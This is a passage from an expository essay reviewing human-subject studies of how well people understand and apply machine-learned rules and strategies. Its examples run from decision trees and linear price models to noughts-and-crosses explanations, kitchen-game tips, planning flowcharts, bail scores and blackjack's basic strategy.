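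That number is not a safe design limit. Only networks had such high counts, so people may have failed because of the type of model rather than its length. A person would have to answer about 33 questions in a tree to reach 100 operations, and nobody in the experiment had to follow a tree that far. The count also weights looking at a branch the same as multiplying −85 by −2.42, although the multiplication takes a person much longer.

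Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, also found that the length of the path to a verdict matters more than the size of the whole tree. They asked 69 students and researchers up to 98 questions about trees that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles and had between 3 and 11 verdicts. When classifying an animal, people took significantly longer to reach a verdict one level further down in 13 of 18 comparisons. Accuracy stayed at about 98% at every depth.

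The size of the whole tree mattered more when people had to search all of it to answer a question, for example to find a property rare among mammals. On these questions, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. Negative wording in a statement slowed people more than any change in the tree's shape did, and led to more mistakes.

People's ratings of how hard a tree was to understand correlated almost perfectly with its number of verdicts (0.97 across 11 trees), but their performance followed a different pattern. Someone who chooses between two trees by asking users which looks simpler may therefore pick the one that takes longer to use.

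Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top of a tree. One of their measures of difficulty adds up the depth *d* of each verdict, multiplied by a weight *w*:

difficulty = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ.

If each weight is the share of cases that end at that verdict, the result is the average number of questions per case. The top tree of Shapiro's pawn endgame has five questions, but a position needs only 3.6 on average.

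No single measure of size works everywhere. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) scored each model by how quickly people could simulate it. They compared the results with four common proxies, including the number of questions in a decision tree and the average length of a path. The proxy that best matched people's times seemed to vary between data sets. They also mention an earlier case in which doctors preferred longer trees.

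### Visible workings and a flat with three bathrooms

Someone who supervises a machine also has to notice when its answer is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who can simulate a model are better at this. The researchers asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of flats in New York. Four groups had help from a linear model, which used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each flat, and the researchers chose the flats and weights so that all versions of the model made the same predictions for nearly every flat.

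For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. As the researchers expected, people who could see a two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they did not follow it significantly more closely on ordinary flats. On these flats, every group with a model gave better estimates than the group without one, but would have done better still by copying the model.

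The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced small flats with too many bathrooms. The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model valued it at $1.5 million. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who could not, although the researchers had expected them to spot the problem more easily. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model gave an average price of $1.48 million.

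The three-bathroom flat was imaginary, so it had no true price, but the test also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that flat, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who did not, and the group with no model did best. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, produced similar results for the three-bathroom flat.

Visible weights made the error harder to notice for two likely reasons. After working out the model's prediction, people may have used that high figure as a starting point for their own estimate. Or they may have been too busy with the weights to notice that the flat was odd.

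Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two more experiments. In one, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer made a difference. In the other, people didn't have to guess the model's prediction. Those who saw the weights still did worse, but the difference disappeared when a message pointed out that the flat was unusual.

The last experiment makes overload the more likely explanation, because people did worse even when they had not first made their own guess. This is not proof, since the message also told them which flats to doubt. Either way, being able to simulate a model did not help people catch its large errors. Multiplying three bathrooms by $350,000 checks only the model's arithmetic, which can be correct even when the predicted price is far off.

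### Simulation under time pressure

An air traffic controller or a nurse may have only seconds to apply a rule, while people in the alien experiments could take as long as they liked. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people under time pressure guessed rather than risk not answering. The researchers then told participants to put accuracy first, and they think this made any effect of complexity show up as extra time instead of mistakes.

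At work, people who don't have that extra time could make mistakes instead. Someone with two minutes per case can spare the 24 seconds that four more concepts add, but someone with ten seconds has to guess or, as Halford feared, skip part of the rule. The experiments can't show how many people would do either, or which conditions they would skip.

Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. Slack and colleagues describe simulation as a minimum requirement, and people who can't run a rule set with plenty of time are unlikely to run it successfully in a hurry. But passing the test doesn't show that they could run it on a busy ward, with interruptions and several patients to think about.

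Experienced users may be faster than the measured times suggest. Every question in the alien experiments involved a new alien with new preferences, so participants could not learn a rule set through repeated use. A nurse who uses the same dosing chart every day knows where to look. Practice may also reverse the finding about named concepts, because a reader who knows what a name means no longer has to look it up. Lage and colleagues propose testing this with more familiar concepts that appear more often in the rules.

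## When a machine's explanation of a strategy makes people play worse

In the experiments with aliens, trees and flats, people could look at the rules while they used them, but chess players have to rely on memory during a game. Someone who easily understands a written strategy may remember only part of it an hour later, and using only that part can lead to worse play than not using the strategy at all.

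### Ultra-strong machine learning

In 1988 Michie set three standards for programs that learn from examples. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong standard if it also outputs what it has learned as rules or other symbols. *Ultra-strong machine learning* requires the program to teach what it has learned to people, who must then do better than people who have only studied the examples. Quinlan's chess tree met the strong standard, but a chess master couldn't understand it, so it was unlikely to meet the ultra-strong one.

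*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first demonstration of a program meeting Michie's standard, 30 years after he set it. The researchers made up a chemistry problem with the same structure as a family tree. Two substances had a certain relation if a third linked them, as a parent links a grandparent to a grandchild. There were two kinds of link, like mother and father, so the full definition needed four rules. A program called Metagol learned these rules from examples.

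The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic programming. Twenty-two of them first tried to find the definition from the same examples, and one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 correct answers on a seven-question test, then 5.24 on a similar test after seeing the program's rules. The other 21 students saw the rules without trying to find them first, and averaged 4.33.

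Later studies in this line of research express such results as an *explanatory effect*:

explanatory effect = accuracy after a machine's explanation − accuracy after learning alone.

An explanation is beneficial if its effect is positive and harmful if its effect is negative. Students who saw only the rules scored 62%, and those who had seen only the examples scored 25%, so the effect is 37 percentage points. This excludes the student who found the definition unaided and got full marks. Including that student raises the unaided average to 2.0 questions and reduces the effect to 33 points, which is still large.

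It is less certain that the students worked from memory. Muggleton and colleagues define comprehension as what people can do after briefly studying the rules and "without further sight" of them. But in another experiment in the same paper, the rules appeared again beside the questions, and the researchers do not make clear whether they did so in the chemistry test. If they did, the result shows that people can follow four rules they could not have discovered, but gives little evidence about whether they can remember them.

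### The two bounds of the cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tried to predict when an explanation would help or do harm. Their cognitive window, the measurable successor to Michie's human window, sets one bound on the size of the strategy a person has to learn and another on the mental effort of applying it.

They tested it with a winning strategy for noughts and crosses, which a program called MIPlain had learned. The strategy relies on the idea of a *pair*, two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty. For a player using X, it says:

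| X can win in | What to do | Rules in the program |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Complete a line | 1 |
| Two moves | Make a move that leaves X with two pairs and O with none | 2 |
| Three moves | Make a move that leaves X with one pair, so that after O blocks it X can win in two moves | 7 |

The bound on size rests on the assumption that people learn by searching through possible sets of rules for one that fits. The number of sets they can search is

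*B* = *m*ⁿ · *p*^((1+*j*)*n*).

Here *m* is the number of templates for a rule, such as "this is true if these two things are true", and *p* is the number of concepts available to fill them. A rule has at most *j* conditions, and *n* is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can take in.

The formula starts from the number of ways to write one rule. Each rule follows one of *m* templates and has a conclusion and up to *j* conditions, which makes 1 + *j* blanks. Each blank can take any of *p* concepts, so there are *m* · *p*^(1+*j*) possible rules. Raising this to the power *n* gives the number of possible sets of *n* rules.

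For the game, Ai and colleagues used four templates, two concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions, so each rule has 4 × 2³ = 32 possible forms.

| Number of rules | Possible sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | 34,359,738,368 |

If the group's limit is four rules, a strategy that needs seven increases the number of possibilities the learner faces from about a million to about 34 billion. The theory predicts that explaining such a strategy will make people play worse.

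The bound on effort applies to people who have already learned the strategy. Effort here is the total count of symbols a person would have to handle when working through a case. An unknown, a mark, an empty square and a final "true" or "false" each count as 1. A statement counts as 1 plus the total for everything inside it. A noughts and crosses board therefore counts as 10, with one for each of its nine squares and one for the label that identifies it as a board.

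The paper's example is a single move. The top row of the board reads X, X, O; the middle row has only an X in the centre; and the bottom row has an O in each corner.

| Step | Count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a move from this board to an unknown next board | 1 + 10 + 1 | 12 |
| Find a next board, with an X added in the bottom middle | 1 + 10 + 10 | 21 |
| Confirm that the move is allowed | 1 | 1 |
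| Total | | 34 |

The theory compares this kind of total with the total for the most basic solution, which uses only the legal moves and the definition of a win. If the explained strategy's total is no lower, the theory predicts no benefit from the explanation. The two totals are equal for a one-move win. For longer wins, MIPlain's rules have the lower total because the player can count pairs instead of looking ahead.

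The count is crude because it includes mentions of pairs but omits the work of finding them on the board, which may be most of the effort for a beginner. Like Slack and colleagues' count of operations, it also does not reflect how hard each step is for a person.

### Wins in one, two and three moves on the Island Game

Many adults already play noughts and crosses well, so Ai and colleagues disguised it as the Island Game. The game has nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set matches a line in noughts and crosses, but the territories are not arranged in a square, so players are less likely to recognise the game.

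Everyone learned what a pair was and then chose the best move in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then answered nine training questions, each time picking one of two moves and finding out which was right. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures of why the right move worked and the wrong one failed. The researchers had adapted these by hand from MIPlain's rules. Finally, everyone chose the best move in rotated or flipped versions of the first 15 positions, without explanations.

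The main analysis covered 58 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 29 in each group. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanations had no effect.

| Length of win | Prediction | Result for the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One move | No benefit, because the rule is no cheaper than the basic solution | No better than the group that learned alone |
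| Two moves | Benefit possible | Better than the group that learned alone (*p* = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Harm, because seven rules are too many | Worse after the explanations (*p* = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to partial learning. Noughts and crosses shows how this could happen. Suppose X has the top left corner, O has the top middle, and it is X's turn. X can make one pair by taking either the centre or the bottom right corner. If X takes the centre, O has to block in the bottom right, and X can then take the middle left, which makes two pairs and wins. If X takes the bottom right corner, O blocks in the centre and threatens a line of its own, and every move after that is forced until the game is drawn. A player who remembers only "make one pair" has no way to choose between the two squares, and may have stopped looking ahead because the rule seemed to make that unnecessary.

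Participants' descriptions of their strategies fit this account. The researchers asked some participants to explain their moves from the final test, and graded the answers by how well they matched MIPlain's rules. None of the 86 answers about three-move wins earned a high grade. But the group that had learned alone couldn't describe the strategy either, so poor descriptions alone don't account for why explanations would make people play worse.

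### How strong the evidence of harm is

The low *p*-value for three-move wins makes the result look clearer than it is. The effect of an explanation is the difference in performance between people who received it and people who did not. Ai and colleagues write that the group given explanations performed worse after them. This wording doesn't make clear whether *p* = 0.005 comes from comparing that group with the other group or with its own earlier scores. A fall from its earlier scores could also come from tiredness, which would affect both groups.

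The evidence for the gain on two-move wins is weaker than for the loss on three-move wins. Comparing three lengths of win gave three chances to find a difference. A simple correction for this divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three, to 0.017, which the loss meets and the gain doesn't.

Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent benefit or harm from the explanations. The participants were undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers suggest that the adults knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the researchers made them after seeing the results.

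The Island Game trial also had a student sample, from the University of Bamberg, but it was too small to confirm anything. Of the thirteen students who took part, the analysis of scores used nine, two who learned alone and seven who had explanations. In both samples the researchers kept only people whose first scores were within one standard deviation of the average. This removed players who had little left to learn, but the results may not apply to people who start out very weak or very strong.

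The most serious problem is that the researchers set the limit on the number of rules from the same experiment in which they used it to explain the harm. They put it at two for the Mechanical Turk group and four for the students, based on how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe. A proper test would fix the limit first and then predict the results for new people or a new game. Any limit from two to six rules would have fitted these results equally well, because the strategies had one, two or seven rules.

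The formula for *B* is no more precise than a simple count of rules. If the templates, concepts and conditions stay the same, a strategy exceeds the bound exactly when it has more rules than the limit. The formula also assumes that people have to search billions of alternatives to find the rules. That is doubtful here, because somebody who reads an explanation gets the rules directly and should not need to search for them.

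The number of rules can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. In their other experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students definitions of family relations. Great-grandparent took eight rules when written in terms of mothers and fathers, or three if the definition included the concept of a parent. Ancestor took four either way. Students averaged about 6.2 correct answers out of seven on great-grandparent and 4.2 on ancestor. For students who saw the eight-rule version, a measure based only on the number of rules would have predicted lower scores on great-grandparent. The definition of ancestor refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), so the reader has to apply the same rules repeatedly and keep track of each round. Ancestor was also the last problem for everyone, so fatigue may have lowered its scores.

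The Island Game gives some evidence that an explanation can do harm, but much weaker evidence that the cognitive window predicts when this happens. The finding of harm is still a useful warning for designers, who might assume that people will at worst ignore an explanation.

### Teaching merging before sorting

If a seven-rule strategy is too much at once, a teacher could break it into smaller parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with *merge sort*, which puts a list in order by treating each item as a list of one, then repeatedly merging two ordered lists into a longer one. The list 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 first becomes three ordered pairs, (4, 6), (2, 5) and (1, 3). Merging the first two pairs gives 2, 4, 5, 6, and merging that with the third gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

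Learning to merge first should make sorting much easier to learn, according to the researchers' measure, which raises the number of concepts a person can build rules from to the power of the number of rules they still need. A person who can already merge has eight concepts and needs three more rules, which gives 8³ = 512. A person who can't merge has six concepts and needs five rules, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776.

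The participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight. They could not see the weights and had to compare two fruits at a time on a balance. Some learned to merge before learning to sort, and others learned in the opposite order. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned. The researchers recruited 124 people from Mechanical Turk and analysed the 79 with middling scores on a reasoning test, with 19 or 20 in each of the four groups.

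People who had learned merging first sorted significantly better in the final test (*p* = 0.001). The explanations did not significantly affect merging or sorting scores. Ai and colleagues had predicted that explanations would not help with merging, because the explained method took no less effort to apply than the basic one. But with about 40 people on each side of the comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

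How recently people had practiced sorting could also explain the effect of the order. Everyone took the sorting test last. People who learned merging first went straight from sorting practice to the test, while the others, who did worse, had the merging lessons in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such effects. Giving everyone a second sorting lesson just before the test would have made the comparison fairer.

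The explanations may have changed how people sorted, even though average scores stayed the same. The researchers compared each person's weighings with those of 24 sorting programs. Of the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 7 used something like *quicksort* at least once in practice, and 13 did in the test. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into lighter and heavier, and repeats this with each part. Answers that used it scored higher than the group's other answers (0.83 against 0.73, where 1 is a perfect order).

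Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number using something like merge sort rose from two to nine. Oddly, the people who saw explanations of merging took up quicksort instead. The researchers also tested other methods in each group and reported the most striking changes, so some of these shifts could be due to chance.

### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting studies, people had to turn the program's rules into readable explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used language models to do this. The task was to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test rules out half of the possible faults, whichever result it gives.

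The researchers scored each choice by how much information it would provide. If *q* is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the information in bits is

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven provides 0.54. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem earned 1.

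A program learned the strategy as a set of rules. Two language models specialised in computer code translated the rules into English, and a third model combined the translations into an explanation. Three models then rated these explanations above ones that a model had written without the translations. For the Island Game and sorting tasks, they also rated explanations produced this way above the handmade ones from the earlier studies.

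A highly rated explanation could still be wrong. One model, working without the translations, gave the wrong method for circuits with branches, and the judges still scored its explanation 8, 6 and 9. The researchers therefore checked the top quarter of explanations themselves before choosing which to use with people.

The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and excluded six who took too long. Of the remaining 144, 40 learned alone, 62 read the models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by experts. All of them then chose which test to do first in three kinds of problem where the same strategy works: electrical circuits, water pipes with a blockage, and finding a number in an ordered list.

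In the preregistered analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly on any task (*p* = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). Neither kind of explanation helped people learn significantly more than they did alone.

The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. On circuits, those given the experts' explanations did better than those who had learned alone (*p* = 0.046) and those given the models' explanations (*p* = 0.038). The models' explanations still showed no advantage over learning alone. Ai and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and a single question is a noisy measure of who started out strong. If that question came after the teaching, as the design suggests, the explanations could also have affected who was selected. The researchers found some similar advantages on the other two tasks, but only after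 also dividing people by how long they had spent reading, and for pipes only on the harder questions.

Differences in length and terminology may explain why the experts' versions worked better. To explain how to choose a test, the experts used 38 words, telling readers to work out the two groups for each test and then choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The models' version took about 320 words and introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder". Readers had to learn what each name meant before they could use it, and in Lage and colleagues' experiments, new concepts of this kind slowed people down more than extra lines did.

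Length may not be the main reason. The experts told readers where to start and which cables to trace when dividing the circuit into groups. The models' instructions for this task included an "exclusively powers check" but didn't explain how to do it by hand. A shorter version of the same text would still have lacked that explanation. Researchers would have to test long and short explanations containing the same instructions to separate the two possible causes.

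The trial is good evidence that ratings by language models are a poor substitute for testing an explanation on people. The judges used the experts' short explanations as reference answers, so the trial does not show that they preferred the models' explanations to the experts'. The models' explanations came from early 2025 models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had asked these models to be clear and concise, but the judges also scored explanations on depth and level of detail. Newer models, or the same models told to write three sentences that a person could follow from memory, might teach people more.

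## Shortening a strategy to a tip, a flowchart or a small table

A strategy that fits into three sentences usually leaves something out. Someone who follows it perfectly will do worse than someone who follows the full strategy perfectly, but people make fewer mistakes with short strategies. A designer who has to choose between them needs to compare

value in use = value if carried out perfectly − loss from mistakes.

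Suppose a full strategy is worth 100 points, but its users lose 15 to mistakes and end up with 85. A shorter version is worth 92, but its users lose only 2 and end up with 90. Shortening the strategy lowers its value by 8 points but reduces the loss from mistakes by 13. If users of the full version lost only 5 points to mistakes, they would end up with 95, and the designer should not shorten it.

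In an experiment described in *Choosing Complexity* (2026), people choose a short or a long rule and then have 60 seconds to follow it without a mistake. Under the short rule, they choose *x* until they see an *a*, then switch to *y*. Under the long one, they switch only after seeing an *a*, later a *b*, and later another *b*. Success pays $6.50 with the short rule and $11 with the long one, and failure pays $1 with either. Someone who never fails with the short rule will earn more on average with the long one only if 1 + 10*p* is more than 6.50, where *p* is their chance of following the long rule perfectly. So *p* has to be above 55%, and people who overrate their accuracy will choose the long rule too often.

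Advisers may also keep advice short to protect their reputations. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) presents a mathematical model of an expert who wants to be right and to look competent. A complex rule is more accurate, but its results also reveal how good the expert is. An expert who worries enough about reputation therefore gives the simple rule, even though the client would do better with the complex one. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that short advice may not come from a careful comparison like the one above.

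### One tip for a busy kitchen

The shortest useful piece of a strategy is a single rule. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the one rule that would most improve people's play in a computer game about running a kitchen. The player has to get four burgers chopped, cooked and plated in as few time steps as possible, using three workers with different skills:

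| Worker | Steps to chop | Steps to cook | Steps to plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The best possible result is 20 steps. In a harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the best possible result with the other two workers is 34 steps.

The method for finding a tip has five steps:

1. Record how people play without help.
2. Train a program to play the game well by trial and error.
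3. Use the program to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the final result if the player takes action *a* in situation *s* and everything after that goes as well as possible.
4. For each candidate tip, go through the recorded games, replace the player's action with the tip's wherever the tip applies, and add up the changes in *Q*.
5. Choose the tip with the highest total.

Suppose a player has the chef plate a burger, and the program estimates that the game will take 12 more steps, compared with 9 if the chef had kept cooking. The tip "chef should never plate" is credited with saving three steps at that moment. A tip that corrects a common but harmless habit gets almost no credit.

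The researchers also merged rules about individual burgers into simpler ones, such as "server should cook twice". In pilot studies, players could not apply combinations of tips, even when the combinations were part of the best strategy.

In the main experiment, some players saw the algorithm's tip and others saw none. A third group saw the tip that earlier players had most often recommended, and a fourth saw one from a cruder program that looked for frequent differences between people's play and the best play, without asking how much each difference cost. The table gives average steps in the final round, from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. (The article's main text has 22.5 instead of 22.99 for the algorithm's tip with all three workers.)

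| | All three workers | Without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 20 | 34 |
| Algorithm's tip | 22.99 | 37.14 |
| Earlier players' tip | 24.06 | 37.62 |
| Cruder program's tip | 24.04 | 38.37 |
| No tip | 23.86 | 37.82 |

The algorithm's tip beat all the alternatives by a statistically significant margin in both versions. It closed about a fifth of the gap between unaided play and the best possible result. In the version without the chef, 19% of the players who saw the tip found a perfect solution, compared with less than 1% of everyone else. But these results exclude about 42% of the people who started the experiment, including anyone who failed to finish a round within 45 steps, so the averages leave out some of the weakest players.

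The gains were also smaller than the algorithm had predicted. It had estimated savings of 2.1 and 1.8 steps for the average player, but the actual differences were about 0.9 and 0.7. The estimates assume that everyone follows the tip, and many people did not. The tip, "server should cook twice", sounds wrong to someone who has just learned that the server is the slowest cook. The share of players who followed it more than doubled over four rounds, but stayed below the share who followed the earlier players' tip, "server should cook once". This second tip was wrong, but it was close to what people did with no tip at all. Even so, one player who received it commented: "It stunk honestly. The server takes forever to cook."

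Getting more people to follow the tip did little to improve their results. In a follow-up with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues paid some of them to follow it for two rounds. In the last round, after the payments had stopped, compliance was 18 percentage points higher than among unpaid players, but the paid players finished only 0.4 steps sooner. Paying people and also telling them that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13 points and saved almost no time. A player who makes the server cook twice still has to rearrange everyone else's work around it. Players who had worked out the tip's value for themselves were more likely to do this. They also learned, without being told, to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once.

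The cruder program's tip, "sous-chef should plate twice", was also part of the perfect strategy, but people who received it did worse than people with no tip. It concerned a stage near the end of the game and did not address the earlier bottleneck in cooking. Part of a correct strategy can therefore make people do worse when they use it alone.

### A flowchart for gathering information

A flowchart can hold several connected rules. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) tested flowcharts with a game in which a monkey climbs a tree. The tree has 12 hidden rewards on three levels, some of them negative, and the monkey can take any of six paths to the top. Looking at a reward before the climb costs $1. The player decides which rewards to look at and when to stop looking.

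The researchers first computed the best strategy, which covers more than 16 million states of knowledge by their count. Then their algorithm, AI-Interpret, shortened it:

1. Run the best strategy and record 64 demonstrations.
2. Describe each recorded choice by the answers to thousands of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reward is on the highest level that still has hidden rewards.
3. Group similar choices, and discard any group with less than 2.5% of the total.
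4. Search for a rule that accounts for the remaining choices and has no more than five conditions in a row.
5. Test the rule in 100,000 simulated games. Accept it if it earns at least 70% of what the best strategy earns, and prefer a simpler rule if a more complex one is hardly better.
6. If no rule passes, discard the group that is hardest to describe and search again.

People then translated the rules into plain questions and drew the flowcharts. When the largest rewards were at the top of the tree, the flowchart amounted to looking at top rewards until a 48 appeared, then climbing. When the largest were at the bottom, looking at all three bottom rewards was enough.

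Readers can easily check the second flowchart's value by hand. Each bottom reward is equally likely to be −$48, −$24, $24 or $48. The best of three is $48 in 37 cases out of 64, $24 in 19, −$24 in 7 and −$48 in 1, which averages $31.50. The rewards higher up average zero, so subtracting $3 for looking leaves $28.50, close to the $28.47 in the researchers' simulation.

In three experiments with 157, 146 and 119 people, half the participants had the flowchart beside the game or worked through it question by question, and half played without it. The figures are average scores per game.

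| Largest rewards | Best strategy | Flowchart, no mistakes | People with flowchart | People without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | 39.97 | 39.17 | 34.47 | 28.41 |
| At the bottom | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.02 | 22.75 |
| Same on every level | 9.33 | 7.03 | 5.95 | 4.17 |

The improvement was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second (*p* = 0.14), where most people would look at the nearest rewards even without a flowchart. In the three experiments, people who had the flowchart made choices that agreed with it 67%, 71% and 59% of the time on average, compared with 47%, 49% and 31% for people who did not have it. These rates may be inflated, because the researchers paid the flowchart groups for following it and the other groups for their scores. In a fourth experiment, flowcharts improved decisions more than feedback on each first move did.

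The table lets readers separate the two losses in the trade-off. With the largest rewards at the top, shortening the strategy lowered scores by 0.8 points and people's mistakes lowered them by another 4.7. With equal rewards, shortening lowered scores by 2.3 points and mistakes by only 1.1. Participants in the equal-rewards experiment trained for much longer, and the researchers excluded the one-fifth who kept failing the quizzes, which probably explains some of the difference.

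These experiments do not show that shortening the strategy was worthwhile, because nobody in them tried to follow the full version. With equal rewards, the full strategy would beat the flowchart only if people following it lost less than 3.4 points to mistakes. That seems unlikely for a strategy with millions of entries, but a slightly longer flowchart might have been better than either.

### Rounded scores and fast-and-frugal trees

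In the kitchen and the monkey's tree, a computer can work out the best strategy from the rules of the game. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has no such rules, only records of past cases. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (Jung and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for turning such records into a score that people can add up in their heads. Its name, *select-regress-and-round*, describes the steps:

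1. Select the few features that best predict the outcome.
2. Fit a regression, which gives each feature a weight.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is a chosen whole number *M*, and round the rest:

rounded weight = round(*M* × weight ÷ largest weight, ignoring signs).

Suppose the small lender in the earlier example fits a regression and gets weights of 0.50 for each £10,000 of income, 0.24 for each year in the job and −1.30 for each missed payment. With *M* = 5, these become 1.92, 0.92 and −5, which round to the 2, 1 and −5 the lender was using. Rounding changes the decision only for applicants near the limit of eight points. Someone who earns £20,000 after four years in the job, with no missed payments, scores exactly 8 and gets the loan, but would have scored 7.54 and been refused without rounding.

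Jung and colleagues found that rules of this kind did better than judges on past bail decisions, and as well as a sophisticated statistical model. Across 22 prediction problems, the rules came close to standard regression models while using far less information. But nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the comparison with judges depends on estimates. It also assumes that people apply the score correctly every time. No judge was using the score, so the study couldn't measure compliance. Many of Slack and colleagues' participants struggled to calculate a linear score, but they had to multiply decimals, and small whole numbers should be much easier.

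*Fast-and-frugal trees* avoid arithmetic altogether. They sort cases into two classes by asking one question at a time, and at least one answer to every question settles the matter. Shapiro's top tree for the pawn endgame has this form. If half of the remaining cases leave at each question, a tree with four questions needs an average of

(1 × ½) + (2 × ¼) + (3 × ⅛) + (4 × ⅛) = 1.875 questions.

*Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) uses such trees to decide who should receive a treatment and notes that some patients can therefore skip tests that others need.

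To grow a tree, the program finds the question that best separates the cases, then repeats the process with the cases that are left. At each level it tries both a "yes" exit and a "no" exit, as *How to "DODGE" Complex Software Analytics?* (2019) explains. Four levels give 2⁴ = 16 trees, and the program keeps the one that works best on the training data. *Can You Explain That, Better?* (2018) labels each tree by its exits, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". In tree 01110, cases that exit at the first question get a "no", those that exit at the next three get a "yes", and the rest get a "no".

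Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, used the method to predict which parts of a program contain faults. Their trees had five lines or fewer and did better than leading prediction methods. The researchers tested the trees on data, not on people, so the study measures how well a short rule works but not how much is lost when people make mistakes applying it.

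A shorter rule can work better than a longer one even when people apply both without mistakes. This can happen when a model is fitted to a limited number of past cases, because a complex model may also fit coincidences in those cases that won't recur. In a game with known rules, the computed strategy contains no such coincidences, so shortening it can only lower its value or leave it the same.

### Blackjack's basic strategy

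Blackjack is the best-known game for which ordinary people try to learn a computed strategy. Each player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over, which is called busting. Face cards count as ten and an ace counts as one or eleven. Players can see one of the dealer's cards when they decide whether to draw another card or stand. The dealer must draw on 16 or less and stand on 17 or more.

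Roger Baldwin, Wilbert Cantey, Herbert Maisel and James McDermott, who met in the US Army, worked out the first accurate strategy. They spent eight months on the calculations using Army desk calculators, according to GGB News' *Blackjack Groundbreaker Baldwin Dies*, and published the result in 1956. Drawing and standing depend on an equation that Ford, in *Summary of "The Optimum Strategy in Blackjack"*, sets out. If *x* is the player's total, *T* the dealer's final total and *J* the player's total after drawing, then the gain from drawing is

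*A* − *B* − *C*.

Here *A* = P(*J* = *T* ≤ 21) + 2P(*T* < *J* ≤ 21) covers the ties and wins that a better total brings. *B* = P(*T* = *x*) + 2P(*T* < *x*) covers the ties and wins the player gives up by abandoning the current total. *C* = 2P(*J* > 21)P(*T* > 21) is the loss from busting when the dealer would have bust anyway.

Suppose the player has 12, the dealer shows a 2, and the pack is so large that the cards already dealt make no difference. *B* is zero because the dealer never stops below 17. The dealer busts 35.4% of the time, and four cards in thirteen would bust the player, so *C* is 2 × 0.308 × 0.354 = 0.218. *A* is 0.257, so drawing gains about 0.257 − 0.218 = 0.039 of the bet over standing. With 13, a nine would also bust the player, which raises *C* to 0.272 and makes standing better.

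There are 55 possible pairs of starting cards and ten cards the dealer can show, or 550 situations. Grouping hands by their total leaves 15 ordinary totals, eight hands with one ace (apart from ace and ten, which is already 21) and ten pairs. That makes a table of 33 rows and ten columns, or 330 entries. Many neighbouring entries are the same, so the part about drawing with no ace in the hand shrinks to three lines:

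| Dealer shows | Lowest total on which to stand |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 12 |
| 7 or higher, or an ace | 17 |

The full strategy also covers hands with an ace, when to double the bet and when to split a pair into two hands. The Tech (2008), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that the four men published a popular book for $1.75 with a pull-out chart for all of this. Before a trip to Las Vegas in 1958, the mathematician Edward Thorp condensed the main features onto a card that fitted in his palm, according to UCI Libraries' *A Winning Hand*.

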